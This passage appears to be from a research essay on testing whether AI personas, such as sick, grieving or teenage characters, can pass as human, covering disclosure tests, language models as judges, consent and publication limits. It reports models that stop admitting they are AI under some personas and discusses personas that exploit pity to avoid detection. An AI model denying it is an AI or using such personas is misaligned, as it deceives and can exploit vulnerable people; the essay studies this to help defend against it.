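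Existing tests cover parts of this. Gausen and colleagues asked only in English and in single exchanges. The UK institute's summary of *RealityTest* reports that asking 20 turns later had no consistent effect. Depending on the conversation, the same model could become much more honest, much less honest or stay the same, though some models disclosed less over time. An average over many topics could therefore hide a persona under which a model stops admitting it is an AI.

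The questions should come from real people, because wording matters a lot and *RealityTest* found that people's questions vary far more than machine-generated ones. The personas should also have instructions of similar length, because Gausen and colleagues found that more detailed character descriptions could reduce disclosure. Otherwise a sick character might seem less honest than a healthy one only because its medical history made its instructions longer.

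Graders should sort answers by whether the agent admits to being AI, evades the question or claims to be human. A language model can do most of this grading. The grades from the model used for *RealityTest* closely matched those of human graders on a sample of 305 answers. This part of the testing costs little because it needs no human judges, and developers could add it to the tests they already run.

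### Can language models replace the judges?

Using language models as judges would make the main test far cheaper. But the test has to predict which AI agents people will miss, and models can be much worse or much better than people at spotting them.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT models the same pairs of written answers as their human judges. GPT-4 was worse than people at identifying answers from its own model generation (d' of 0.79). When asked to pick the human's answer, it was wrong more often than right (d' of −1.11), because in this task it treated longer answers as a sign of a human. It also favoured whichever answer came first. GPT-5 scored about 2.0 in both tasks, far better than people. A model that matches human judges today may differ greatly from them after its next update.

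The choice of model judge matters just as much. On the transcripts Hager and colleagues used, accuracy ranged from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 55% for the original human judges. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged spoken conversations and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. Several of the models classified most conversations as human.

A judge whose overall accuracy differs from people's could still rank personas as people do. The 19-year-old persona misled both people and two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so tests with either model would have correctly predicted that the persona makes an AI harder to detect. Tests with the detector GPTZero would not have. This is encouraging for the two language models, but it only compares one persona with no persona, so it doesn't show that they would rank a sick character and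 a rude one as people do.

These models also read conversations that people had conducted, and models behave differently when they ask their own questions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), language models trying to tell other models apart asked more science and logic questions than human judges do in Turing tests. A character who says she has just lost her mother might stop a person from setting her a logic puzzle. She probably wouldn't stop a model, so simulated judges could badly underrate how hard it is to detect personas that rely on pity. Instructing a model to act like a polite, sympathetic stranger might help, but the result would then depend on how well it imitates sympathy.

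For now, models are most useful for screening. They could judge dozens of personas, and people would then test the ones the models detected least often, plus a random selection of the rest. The random selection could reveal personas that fool people but not models.

### Deceiving judges and recruiting vulnerable people

Testing warned judges raises few ethical problems because they have agreed to be fooled. Unwarned judges may spend half an hour comforting somebody who doesn't exist. They should at least agree beforehand to a study that withholds some details, learn the truth immediately afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. Characters in immediate danger, such as a suicidal teenager, should appear only to warned judges. The tests then can't show how well unwarned judges detect these characters, but finding out would mean frightening people who had no chance to refuse.

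The controls face a different risk, since a stranger may judge them to be machines. Someone who has relearned to write after a stroke could find that humiliating, so the researchers should let each person choose whether to hear the verdicts. They should also pay everyone the same. In Wellyanto and colleagues' game, the real person earned $5 when the judge recognised them and nothing when the judge chose the impersonator. That is harmless among friends, but the same rule would pay disabled controls less if judges mistook them for machines.

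Consent is hardest to get for the personas that matter most. Children would need a parent's permission and an adult checking the messages, which could change how they write. Researchers can't responsibly recruit people in the middle of a crisis. They could ask volunteers to talk about a past crisis, but a calm account of past grief is a poor match for a bot that claims to be grieving now. Estimates of d' may always be less certain for distress than for language or age.

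### What to publish

A ranking of the hardest personas to detect would be useful to fraudsters, and published data has already helped researchers make models more humanlike. *HAL* (2026), a project with that aim, used 557 released games from Jones and Bergen's work measuring how well people detect machines. Language models guessed which witness was human and explained why. The researchers condensed the models' 2,735 reasons into a list of traits that make a witness seem human.

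Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed analysis of the cues that misled their judges, saying they were concerned that developers would tune models to the benchmark. Publishing the analysis would also have helped anyone building a deceptive bot, but without it, other researchers can't check the findings.

Keeping the results secret also protects people less than it seems to, because a fraudster who sends thousands of messages can compare personas by counting replies, without measuring d' or using matched controls. Helplines, moderators and regulators don't find out which bots they missed, so they would gain more from the results. If a test showed, for instance, that a claimed illness makes volunteers less willing to accuse anyone of being a bot but no worse at telling bots from patients, that would be a reason to give volunteers a polite way to ask. The same finding would hardly help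 a fraudster.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the design, the sample sizes and the effect of each type of trait, including d' and c for the controls. The exact prompts, the full conversations and any list of telltale cues should go only to researchers who agree to conditions on their use. The conversations need that protection anyway, since they contain real patients' accounts of their illnesses. If one persona is exceptionally hard to detect, the researchers should tell the developer first and allow time to test whether its model admits to being an AI while playing that persona.
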